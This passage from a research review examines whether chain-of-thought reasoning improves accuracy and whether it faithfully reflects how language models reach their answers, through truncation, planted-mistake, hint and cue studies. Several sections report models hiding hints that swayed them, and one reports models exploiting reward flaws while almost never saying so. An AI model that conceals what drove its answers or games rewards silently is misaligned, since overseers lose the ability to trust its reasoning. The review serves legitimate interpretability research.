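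*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences. It treats reasoning as a series of moves between states and finds that a chain of thought has an advantage when every move follows the same local rule, because the examples then provide evidence about that rule at every step. Long addition works like this, since each column follows the same procedure, but a rule such as "replace the second number with an 8" has no repeated steps.

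### Do newer studies find the same thing?

Studies from 2026 still find large gains in mathematics and small or negative effects elsewhere. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), writing out the steps raised the accuracy of three models by about 60 points on two sets of mathematics problems, 3 points on MMLU and 1 point on school science questions. The small effects on the last two appeared only after the researchers extracted the answers correctly. On a set of programming problems, the effect ranged from a loss of 29 points for a small Qwen model to a gain of 23 points for another model.

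*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that writing out reasoning steps made models that interpret images less accurate. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points when the model had to locate something in a picture and by 4.8 when it had to count objects. The paper suggests that the extra steps may be unnecessary or distracting when the task is mainly perceptual. This resembles the result for faces, though locating and counting objects are not the same as finding a rule.

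Neither study repeats the pattern tests. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still relies on Liu and colleagues for its claim that written steps can hurt rule learning when the rules have exceptions. These tests are also harder to repeat on the newest models than they were in 2023, because the experimenter needs direct answers for comparison. Zheng and colleagues had to leave reasoning models out of their main experiment because those models couldn't answer directly. Without a version of the same model that skips the reasoning, an experimenter can't tell whether a low score comes from interference or from a weaker model.

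## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Written steps can help or harm an answer only if the answer depends on them. The transcripts from 2023 give some hints about whether it does, but they cannot show what the model would have answered if the steps had been different. Researchers have since tested this by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changed. Some models' answers did not depend on much of the written reasoning, while others' depended on it closely. Chain-of-thought prompting can fail to help in either case.

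### Two transcripts from GPT-4

Gendron and colleagues printed GPT-4's chain of thought for one pointer-value puzzle, in which the solver reads the first number, skips that many of the others, and gives the next one.

| List | Answer | Numbers that appear once |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 8, 4, 8, 0, 8, 9, 6, 6, 4, 8] | 0 | 3, 0, 9 |
| [8, 3, 0, 8, 9, 3, 0, 5, 8, 1, 3] | 1 | 9, 5, 1 |
| [4, 6, 8, 1, 8, 3, 4, 1, 3, 0, 1] | 3 | 6, 0 |
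| [1, 5, 8, 7, 1, 9, 4, 5, 5, 9, 0] | 8 | 8, 7, 4, 0 |
| [6, 1, 6, 3, 9, 2, 2, 1, 9, 9, 8] | 1 (not shown to the model) | 3, 8 |

The last list starts with 6, so the solver skips 1, 6, 3, 9, 2 and 2 and arrives at 1.

GPT-4 wrote that the answer is the number that appears only once. It then checked the four examples and wrote that each answer appears once in its list, but the third answer, 3, appears twice. It also did not mention that every list contains several numbers that appear once. For the new list, it counted every number correctly, listed 3 and 8 as appearing once each, and answered 3 because 3 comes first. Choosing the first number that appears once would have given the wrong answer in three of the four examples.

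This chain is clearly unsound, but it shows no sign of being unfaithful, because its rule, counts and tie-break do lead to the answer 3. The text alone cannot rule out that GPT-4 reached 3 first and produced the tie-break to fit. An experimenter could test this by editing the chain to say that 3 appears twice and checking whether the answer changes to 8.

In GPT-3.5-Turbo's chain for the same puzzle, the rule was to count how often the most common number appears and subtract 1. For the first list, the model correctly counted four 8s but concluded that the answer is 0, although 4 − 1 = 3. The prompt had already given 0 as the answer, so the model seems to have altered this step to match. But for the new list, it counted three 9s and answered 2, as its rule required.

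The second GPT-4 transcript uses the list function that replaces the second number with an 8. The model named the right rule at once, restated all four examples correctly and gave the right answer. The chain is sound, but its faithfulness is harder to judge because the text doesn't show how the model found the rule. The written rule may still have guided the answer.

In the outputs that Gendron and colleagues printed, the clearest signs of unfaithfulness come from direct prompts, where some models answered first and then added an explanation without being asked. In one puzzle, the rule was to return the third number, and the new list was [9, 5, 7, 2]. Text-Davinci-3 answered 2 and added that the output is the last number in the list, which is false for all four examples. In a shape puzzle written in letters, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered B and then wrote that the right option must start with the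 letter A. None of the eight options did, and it still concluded that the answer was B. These explanations look post-hoc, but they provide little evidence about chains of thought written before the answer.

### Tests that change the chain

The standard tests of whether the answer depends on the written steps come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question. They altered these chains, which averaged four sentences, in four ways.

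In the first test, the experimenter cuts the chain of thought short and asks for the answer, first with none of the chain, then with its first sentence, then with its first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer every time, the removed sentences made no difference to it, and the reasoning was probably post-hoc.

In the second test, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to make it wrong, and the tested model continues from there. In one question, 30% of an invented population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20%, the model evidently used the altered number, since it calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the nearest option, though 7.2% is slightly nearer.

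The third test checks for information hidden in the wording. Another model, which has not seen the question, paraphrases the beginning of the chain, and the tested model continues from there. If the original wording had carried a code that only the tested model could use, paraphrasing should have lowered accuracy, but it made almost no difference.

The fourth test replaces the whole chain with rows of dots. A longer text gives the model more computation before it answers, which the model might use to solve the problem without writing down the steps. But the dots did not raise accuracy, and they slightly lowered it on some tasks.

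The results of the first two tests varied widely from task to task. In the table, a dependence score of 0 means the alteration never changed the answer. For the cutting test, the score is roughly 1 minus the share of answers that stayed the same, averaged over all the cuts.

| Task | Direct → with steps (%) | Change (points) | Dependence, chain cut | Dependence, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
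| AQuA (algebra) | 28 → 43 | +15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 → 43 | +1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 → 71 | +3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 → 66 | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 → 63 | +4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82 → 84 | +2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 88 → 90 | +2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
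| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 96 → 96 | +0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Written steps barely changed accuracy on LogiQA or ARC-Easy. On ARC-Easy, the model's answers almost never depended on the chain, but on LogiQA they depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. On HellaSwag, accuracy fell even though the answers depended on the chain at least as much as they did on four tasks where accuracy rose. Lanham and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that a chain can be faithful even when it does not improve performance.

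If the answer changes with the chain, they conclude only that the reasoning was not purely post-hoc, because the chain could still leave out something important. They also had no independent way to observe the model's internal reasoning and check their results against it.

### How accuracy can stay level when answers change

A simple model shows how LogiQA and ARC-Easy can both be flat. Let *a* be accuracy with direct prompting and *d* the share of questions on which the model takes its answer from the chain. Let *s* be the accuracy of those answers. Suppose that on the remaining questions the model answers just as it would have done directly, and that the two groups of questions are equally hard. Then

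accuracy with steps = (1 − d)a + ds,

so the change in accuracy is d(s − a).

The change in accuracy is zero if *d* is zero, because the model ignores what it writes. It is also zero if *s* equals *a*, because the chain leads to right answers as often as direct prompting does. In that case many answers may change, but the gains and losses cancel out. Accuracy falls only if the model follows its chains at least some of the time and they are less reliable than its direct answers.

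GPT-4's score on the list functions fell from 51.4% to 47.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, so *d*(*s* − *a*) was −3.8 points. That drop could mean that GPT-4 always followed its chains and they were slightly less accurate than direct answers (*s* = 47.6%), or that it followed them on only a tenth of the puzzles and they were much less accurate (*s* ≈ 13%).

A large drop in accuracy is more informative. On the English multiple-choice shape puzzles, GPT-4 scored 69.7% when answering directly and 10.1 points lower with chain-of-thought prompting. A model that ignored its chains completely would have lost nothing. By the formula, GPT-4 must have followed its chain on at least 10.1/69.7, or 14.5%, of the puzzles, even if every chain it followed was wrong.

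The calculation leaves out two other possible causes of the drop in accuracy: the extra text between the examples and the answer, and scoring errors. But purely post-hoc reasoning would leave accuracy unchanged, so it cannot fully explain most of the 2023 results, in which accuracy fell.

### Does dependence just measure difficulty?

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by a simpler measure, how often writing a chain changes the answer. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues took this as evidence that more capable models tend to give less faithful reasoning.

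Bentham and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They argue that the measure largely reflects how well the model can do the task.

If a model gets a share *a* of the questions right without a chain and a share *b* right with one, it must get at least a + b − 1 right both ways. The two answers are the same on those questions, so they can differ on at most 2 − a − b of the total. On ARC-Easy, where both scores are 96%, the limit is 8%. The chain would look nearly useless on this measure even if the model used every word of it, because the model could also find the answer without it.

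Weak models can distort the measure too. A model that always picks option (A) gives the same answer with or without a chain of thought, even though it hardly reasons in either case. When Bentham and colleagues corrected for this kind of preference, the small models scored as more faithful, and the measure correlated closely with accuracy.

The objection is strongest for easy tasks. On LogiQA, the model got just over 40% right with either prompt, so high accuracy could not have made the answers match. The objection therefore does not undermine the most important finding here, which is that the score stayed flat on a task where the model used its chain.

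### Causes that the chain leaves out

Cutting a chain short shows whether the written steps affected the answer, but not whether something else also did. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by planting a cue in the prompt. For example, an experimenter can arrange the solved examples so that the right option is always (A). If the model then picks (A) on a new question where (A) is wrong, the pattern has probably influenced it. According to Lanham and colleagues' summary of the results, the models' answers followed the cue, but their chains gave a different explanation and never mentioned it.

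The planted cues made these tests somewhat artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked a model whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes the model said yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At most one answer can be right, so the model seems to have leaned toward "yes" for a reason it left out of both arguments.

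This is good evidence of unfaithfulness in the strict sense, but it does little to explain a flat result. A hidden leaning can also affect direct answers, lowering both scores and leaving the difference between them unchanged. The leaning would explain why chain-of-thought prompting did not help only if it roughly cancelled out whatever the written steps contributed.

### Removing one sentence at a time

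In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied a similar test to 16 newer models. They measured what they call necessity by removing one sentence of the chain at a time and recording how often the answer changed. They measured sufficiency by giving the model one sentence alone and recording how often it still reached its original answer. The table shows results for six of the models on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive and solving school mathematics problems.

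| Model | Necessity, reviews (%) | Sufficiency, reviews (%) | Necessity, mathematics (%) | Sufficiency, mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

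For most of the general-purpose models, removing a sentence from the chain of thought rarely changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning "decorative" when it also fails to improve accuracy. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate on the reviews without a chain of thought. Post-hoc reasoning would leave accuracy unchanged in this way.

But low necessity does not always mean that the model ignored its chain. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out steps. It needed the steps, yet removing any one of them changed only 1.4% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty say that the structure of the chain helped and its content did not. A simpler explanation is that the sentences repeat one another. If one sentence says that a shirt costs $12 and the next says that three shirts cost 3 × 12 = 36 dollars, the model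 doesn't need the first.

They reject this objection with a calculation. If a chain contains *k* separate routes to the answer, they argue, then necessity is at most 1/*k*. GPT-5.4's necessity on the reviews was 0.1%, which they say would imply at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number for a film review. But the inequality sets an upper limit on *k*, which is at most 1 divided by necessity, so GPT-5.4 could have had any number of routes up to 1,000. Even two routes could explain a necessity of zero, because if either one leads to the answer, removing a sentence from one of them changes nothing.

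The results for o4-mini are suspicious for a different reason. The film reviews have only two possible answers, so random guessing would match the model's original answer about half the time. Given a single sentence, o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time, and when Basu and Chakraborty just shuffled the sentences, its answer changed 91% of the time. Losing information should not lower the match rate so far below chance. Perhaps o4-mini often gave no usable answer to the altered prompts, and the scoring counted this as a change.

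Basu and Chakraborty also compared dependence with the gain in accuracy for 22 combinations of model and task. Whenever necessity was above 20%, written steps raised accuracy by more than 20 points. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting must help if the steps matter, but this does not follow, because steps can also matter by leading the model to a wrong answer. LogiQA is close to a counterexample, although Lanham and colleagues measured dependence differently. The 22 combinations came from ordinary tasks such as sentiment and mathematics, where a model's written steps are usually reasonable, whereas the rule a model writes for a pattern puzzle is often false.

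### Can a prompt make the steps matter?

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether prompts can make a model use its written reasoning, which would make unfaithful reasoning partly a problem of prompt design. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 100 film reviews, with one prompt telling it to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The necessity of the steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%, and they conclude that prompting cannot make reasoning faithful.

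That is a strong conclusion to draw from one model on one task, particularly a task the model could do about as well without a chain. The percentages also don't account for the chains getting longer. The model wrote an average of 12.3 steps with the standard prompt and 17.6 with the new one, so the number of steps per review whose removal changed the answer rose from roughly 1.7 to 2.7.

A second prompt, which asked the model to go through the signs of sentiment one by one, had a clearer effect. Necessity rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, more than the 5-point change that Basu and Chakraborty treat as meaningful, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The model relied more on its written steps and got more answers wrong, as we would expect if the steps were less reliable than its direct judgment.

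Changing the task had a larger effect. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews, some with a single clue and others with conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. The models used their steps more when the clues conflicted, with necessity rising from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

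### Harder tasks make models follow their mistakes

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied the effect of difficulty more systematically. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. They used grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU), and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH).

The researchers started with questions the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. In mathematics, they changed a number or an operation. In the other tasks, they used text such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

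The model could then ignore the mistake and carry on with the correct reasoning, fix the mistake, or follow it to a wrong answer.

| Task | Accuracy before the change (%) | Ignored the mistake (%) | Corrected it (%) | Followed it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BBH | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The less accurate the model was on a task, the more often it followed the mistake. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where all the questions have four options. Gemma followed 7.5% of the mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and more weakly in a small model trained to reason.

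The type of mistake could explain part of the difference between the tasks, because only the mathematics problems had altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore tested both types of mistake on both kinds of task. Gemma still followed only 6.5% of the text mistakes in GSM8K, but it followed 64.5% of the numerical mistakes in BBH's multistep arithmetic. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to the task and 0.8% to the type of mistake.

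The second figure looks too low. In the original experiment, which used text mistakes, Gemma followed at most 24.2% of them on the same arithmetic task. So changing the type of mistake seems to have made a large difference there, even if difficulty mattered more overall.

It is also hard to tell whether a model ignored a mistake or silently corrected it. Jia and Mu had another language model judge this. Among the cases in which Gemma did not follow the mistake, rewording the judge's instructions changed the share labeled "ignored" from 4.0% to 89.2%. The count of followed mistakes is more reliable, since two people who labeled 500 cases agreed on it every time. But in one group of wrong BBH answers, these annotators judged that the model had ignored the planted mistake in 40% of cases, so those answers were presumably wrong for some other reason.

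This uncertainty matters for faithfulness because a model can reach the right answer either by ignoring its chain or by reading it carefully enough to spot an error. The 94.5% for mathematics therefore does not mean that written steps are useless there. Gemma still wrote the rest of the solution after the altered step, and it may have relied on those new steps.

### Which of these happened on the pattern puzzles?

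GPT-4 scored about the same on pointer-value retrieval with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and below 18% both times. If Jia and Mu's pattern extends to such puzzles, a model this weak at the task should usually base its answer on the steps it writes. GPT-4 seems to do this in the first transcript, where it writes a false rule and reaches a wrong answer from it. The similar scores would then mean that GPT-4 followed its written rules, but that they were about as unreliable as its direct guesses.

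The pattern may not extend so neatly. Jia and Mu planted mistakes in problems that Gemma had already solved, whereas GPT-4 came up with its own false rule. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, models sometimes solved a pattern puzzle after writing a false rule. Models can apparently follow a bad chain on one puzzle and ignore one on the next, and their average score can stay the same while they do both.

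## Do more faithful reasoning or more training fix the failures?

If models fail because their written steps do not reflect how they reach their answers, then tying the answers to the steps should raise accuracy. Two methods from 2023 did this, one by turning the steps into a program that a computer runs and the other by making the model answer a question in separate pieces. Neither clearly supports the unfaithful-reasoning explanation. Newer models have since scored much higher on pattern puzzles, but reasoning models still often leave out things that influenced their answers.

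### Letting a program produce the answer

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) introduced Faithful CoT, a method that splits the work between a language model and a solver. The model translates the question into symbolic steps, such as Python code or a program in Datalog, a language for logical rules. The solver, an ordinary program that follows fixed procedures, then runs the steps to produce the answer.

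Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils. The model writes code that multiplies 17 by 24, and Python returns 408. If the 24 in the code is changed to 25, Python returns 425. Because Python gets the answer only by running the code, the code is faithful by construction and there is no faithfulness score to report. This guarantee doesn't cover how the model came to write the code.

When a solver raises accuracy, the gain may come from fewer calculation errors rather than more faithful reasoning. For example, a model without Python might write that 17 × 24 = 418 and answer 418. That chain is faithful but wrong, and Python would correct only the arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4's written rules gave better results when Python applied them than when GPT-4 did.

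*Logic-LM* (2023) uses the same division of labor for logic problems and claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition is unnecessary in the sense of "faithful" used here. If a model mistranslates "no cats are dogs" as "all cats are dogs", the solver will derive that Tom the cat is a dog. The mistranslation makes the reasoning unsound, but it is still faithful because the program shows exactly how the solver reached its conclusion.

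For pattern puzzles, translating the problem into code is the hard part, because the model has to find the rule first. Gendron and colleagues in effect tried the method on these puzzles when they asked for programs instead of plain answers. The table compares both kinds of answer for the later versions of their models, with one program per puzzle.

| Model and puzzles | Plain answer (%) | Program (%) |
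|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, list functions | 41.6 | 31.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, pointer-value retrieval | 11.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, list functions | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, pointer-value retrieval | 0.0 | 15.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's two changes are both larger than two standard errors, but they go in opposite directions. GPT-4-Turbo barely changed on the list functions, and its 0% may be a scoring error. Writing code is also harder than writing a list, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the method. But if unfaithful steps had been the main problem, a method that forces the answer to follow from the written rule should have done better.

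### Solving the problem before writing the program

Today's reasoning models make the question harder to answer, because they write long reasoning before they write the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied this reasoning in three such models in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*. They collected 2,000 attempts to turn problems into programs, with problems that involved scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends, solving logic grids and stacking blocks. They prompted the models to leave the solving to the program.

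In 85% of the attempts, the model worked on the solution anyway. In one of the paper's examples, Ann, Bob and Cy must be seated in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. A model might work out in its reasoning that Ann can take chair 1, Bob chair 2 and Cy chair 3. It could then write a program that searches through the possible seatings, or one that prints the seating it has already found. Only the first program solves the problem, even though both may produce the same output.

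Most programs searched for the answer themselves. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of their answer from the earlier reasoning. Only 47 printed an answer without computing it, and 40 of those came from GPT-OSS-120B on a single set of problems.

These few cases show how a solver can help. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, 32% of the 84 programs that searched for a solution still got the right answer, compared with none of the 19 that only printed an answer. The successful programs recovered because they checked the constraints properly, so this improvement also came from the solver's reliability.

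Across all the attempts, the share of the reasoning devoted to solving the problem made no detectable difference to accuracy. Amonkar and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem and found that increasing this share by 10 percentage points changed accuracy by 0.7 points (95% range −1.1 to +2.2). They also replaced the values in the problem with placeholders, so only the running program received the real numbers. This eliminated 97% of the premature solving without lowering accuracy.

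The experiment is a limited test of faithfulness. A model can solve a problem in its reasoning and again in code, and the code still produces the output. Only 9% of programs borrowed from the reasoning, so there was little unfaithfulness for the placeholders to remove. Most of the labels also came from another language model, although it agreed with a human annotator on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

### Answering a question in pieces

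The second method from 2023 keeps the reasoning in ordinary language. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a model break each question into simpler ones. For example, to decide whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model generates simpler questions about what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big an average Great Dane is, and how big an average pouch is.

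The version they call factored decomposition works as follows:

1. The model reads the original question and lists some sub-questions.
2. It answers each sub-question in a fresh context, without seeing the original question or the other sub-questions.
3. It reads the answers and updates the list, for example by replacing "that animal" with "a Great Dane". It repeats the process until it has enough information.
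4. It reads the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses an option.

The separate contexts are meant to keep anything misleading in the original question out of the intermediate answers. In a simpler version, the model writes all its sub-questions and answers in one text, much like an ordinary chain of thought.

The researchers tested an Anthropic chat model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, which is long obsolete. They used 300 questions from each of four sets, two of which suit step-by-step reasoning well. To measure faithfulness, they adapted two tests from Lanham and colleagues, one that plants a mistake in the reasoning and one that cuts it short. They also added prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

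| | Direct, with examples | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more dependence) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (%) | 63.1 | 64.7 | 56.5 | 72.6 |

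When the model split a question into sub-questions and answered them all in one text, planted mistakes changed its final answer three times as often as with a chain of thought, and accuracy stayed almost the same. When it answered the sub-questions in separate contexts, its final answers depended even more on the steps, but accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy.

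The drop may have little to do with faithfulness, though, and may have happened because the method lost useful information. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without more context, then repeated them without fixing them. On a set of elementary science questions, separate contexts brought accuracy down to 85.7%, below the 88.0% for direct answers with examples.

The higher dependence scores are open to a similar doubt. A list of short answers may contain less repetition than an ordinary chain of thought, so a mistake planted in the list could change more final answers even if the model relied no more on its reasoning.

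In this experiment, the misleading suggestion best supports the unfaithful-reasoning explanation. The user wrote "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong option, and the model never mentioned this influence in the reasoning that the researchers read. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with a chain of thought but only 9.2 points with separate contexts, which became the most accurate method. An unstated influence can therefore make reasoning go wrong, and keeping it out of the steps can improve the answers.

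But the pattern puzzles of 2023 contained no suggested answer, so something else would have had to mislead the models. The accuracy of direct answers also fell by 16.6 points when the user suggested an answer, so much of the cue's effect occurred without any written reasoning.

These questions also favored methods that make the model rely on its written steps, since ordinary chain-of-thought prompting added 6.3 points on them. On pattern puzzles, where written steps usually lowered accuracy, relying on them more could make results worse. Llama-3.1-405B solved one such puzzle only because its answer didn't follow the false rule it had written.

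### Training a small model on the puzzles

Gendron and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA2 on several of their puzzle sets. They used LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for training by leaving the original parameters unchanged and adjusting a small number of added ones. For the multiple-choice shape puzzles, they used about 9,000 training examples. They then tested the model on new puzzles of the same kind and on two harder kinds it had not seen in training, one with four shapes in each picture instead of one and the other with a small shape inside a big one.

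| Test puzzles | Untrained (%) | Trained in English (%) | Trained in symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shape, English | 13.5 | 97.7 | 96.5 |
| One shape, symbols | 11.4 | 69.4 | 93.8 |
| Four shapes, English | 7.3 | 55.7 | 49.8 |
| Four shapes, symbols | 12.1 | 52.2 | 44.2 |
| Shape inside a shape, English | 0.0 | 53.6 | 76.7 |
| Shape inside a shape, symbols | 0.1 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

(The paper's main results give the untrained model 2.6% on the English puzzles with one shape. The gain is huge from either starting point.)

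The description suggests that the trained model answered directly, with no written steps. If so, its accuracy rose by 84 points without any chain of thought, so a lack of faithful reasoning can't explain its earlier failures on these puzzles, unless "reasoning" includes whatever happens inside the network.

It is less clear what the model learned. Some of these puzzles can be solved from the answer options alone, and 9,000 training examples gave the model many chances to learn that shortcut. The shortcut might work less well when each option describes four shapes, which could explain the drop. Gendron and colleagues instead think the model handled the new notation well but had trouble combining the rules it knew into new ones. Still, 55.7% is far above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so some of what the model learned did transfer.

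Pointer-value retrieval gives a clearer example of narrow learning. All 1,000 training puzzles used the same rule, so the model could learn that rule once and ignore the examples in each prompt. It scored 72.8% on new puzzles with the same rule. In a second test, the answer was instead the last digit of the sum of two neighboring numbers. For [3, 3, 2, 6, 5, 7, 4, 6, 7, 4, 8], the original rule gives 5 and the new one gives 2, because 5 + 7 = 12. The trained model got 9.8% of these right, about the same as guessing a digit at random.

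LLaMA2 seems to have learned something more general from training on the light puzzles. A different set of objects turns on the light in each puzzle, so the model has to use the observations given in that puzzle. After training on 24,000 puzzles, it solved 99.7% of new ones written in English. It also solved all the puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of color, shape and material, and 99.4% of those with more lit examples than the training puzzles had. The same model solved 66.2% when the puzzles were written in symbols.

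ARC scores barely changed. LLaMA2 went from 0.5% to 1.0%, or from about two solved tasks to four. There were only about 400 training tasks, and each used a different rule. The open models were also limited to 128 tokens in a direct answer. A 20-by-20 grid contains 400 numbers, so many answers may have been too long to write out in full.

None of this shows that prompt design explains the failures. Some of the gains may come from learning the answer format, which a better prompt could also have taught. But a model that needs thousands of solved examples to reach a high score probably lacked some of the necessary ability before training, not just a better prompt.

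### From 12% to 98% on colored grids

Later models succeeded on ARC where this small one had failed. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 11.9% of the study's 419 ARC tasks in a single run. A table dated November 10, 2026, on the website AnotherWrapper lists scores of 98.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-1, the current name for the original challenge. It lists 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for four other Claude models. The website cites ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, as its source.

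That is about as well as people do. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, and together they solved every task.

The scores from 2023 and 2026 are not directly comparable. ARC Prize tests leading models on an unpublished "semi-private" set, whereas the 2023 study presumably used tasks that anyone could download. The prompts and scoring also differed. GPT-4 had to answer directly, and the chain-of-thought test left out ARC, so we don't know how writing out steps would have affected its score.

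We also can't credit the whole rise to training in step-by-step reasoning. The newer models differ from GPT-4 in their design and training data too, and may have learned from the many published grid puzzles and solutions. Keeping the test tasks private makes the answers harder to memorize, but doesn't prevent a model from being trained on similar tasks. Even so, differences in the test alone are very unlikely to explain a rise of more than 85 points.

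The 2023 preprint ended with the hypothesis that models trained with the methods of the time lacked "fundamental properties" needed for strong abstract reasoning. Later models have gained whatever was missing for ARC-AGI-1. If unfaithful reasoning explains the earlier failures, these models' written reasoning should also have become faithful.

### Cues that reasoning models leave out

Researchers have tested that prediction with planted cues, though on exam questions instead of pattern puzzles. The largest of these tests, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond.

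He added six types of hint to the prompts. One exploited sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with the user, and others used a visual pattern or metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. There were 41,832 runs, or seven per model and question, presumably one without a hint and one with each type. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

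The models varied widely in how often they acknowledged this. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash 39.7%. Across all models, the rate for sycophancy hints was 53.9%. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

According to Young, Chen and colleagues found lower rates in an earlier 2025 study, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made reasoning only modestly more faithful before the improvement leveled off. When the training led models to exploit flaws in the reward, the models mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. Training can therefore increase a model's reward without making its written reasoning more faithful.

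The percentages depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A five-point gap between two models may therefore not reflect a real difference, though a 50-point gap probably does.

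Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models recognize the influence but suppress mention of it in their final answers. The gap could also arise because a long chain of thought often restates the prompt, including the hint, and a keyword search could count this as an acknowledgment even when the model does not admit to being influenced.

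### Can a model be accurate without being fully faithful?

The cue tests make it difficult to believe a strict version of the unfaithful-reasoning explanation, which holds that models cannot solve hard problems until their written reasoning is fully faithful. Young cites a result from Cornish and Rogers that is especially hard to reconcile with this view. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Not mentioning a helpful hint makes the reasoning less faithful, but it does not make the answer less likely to be right.

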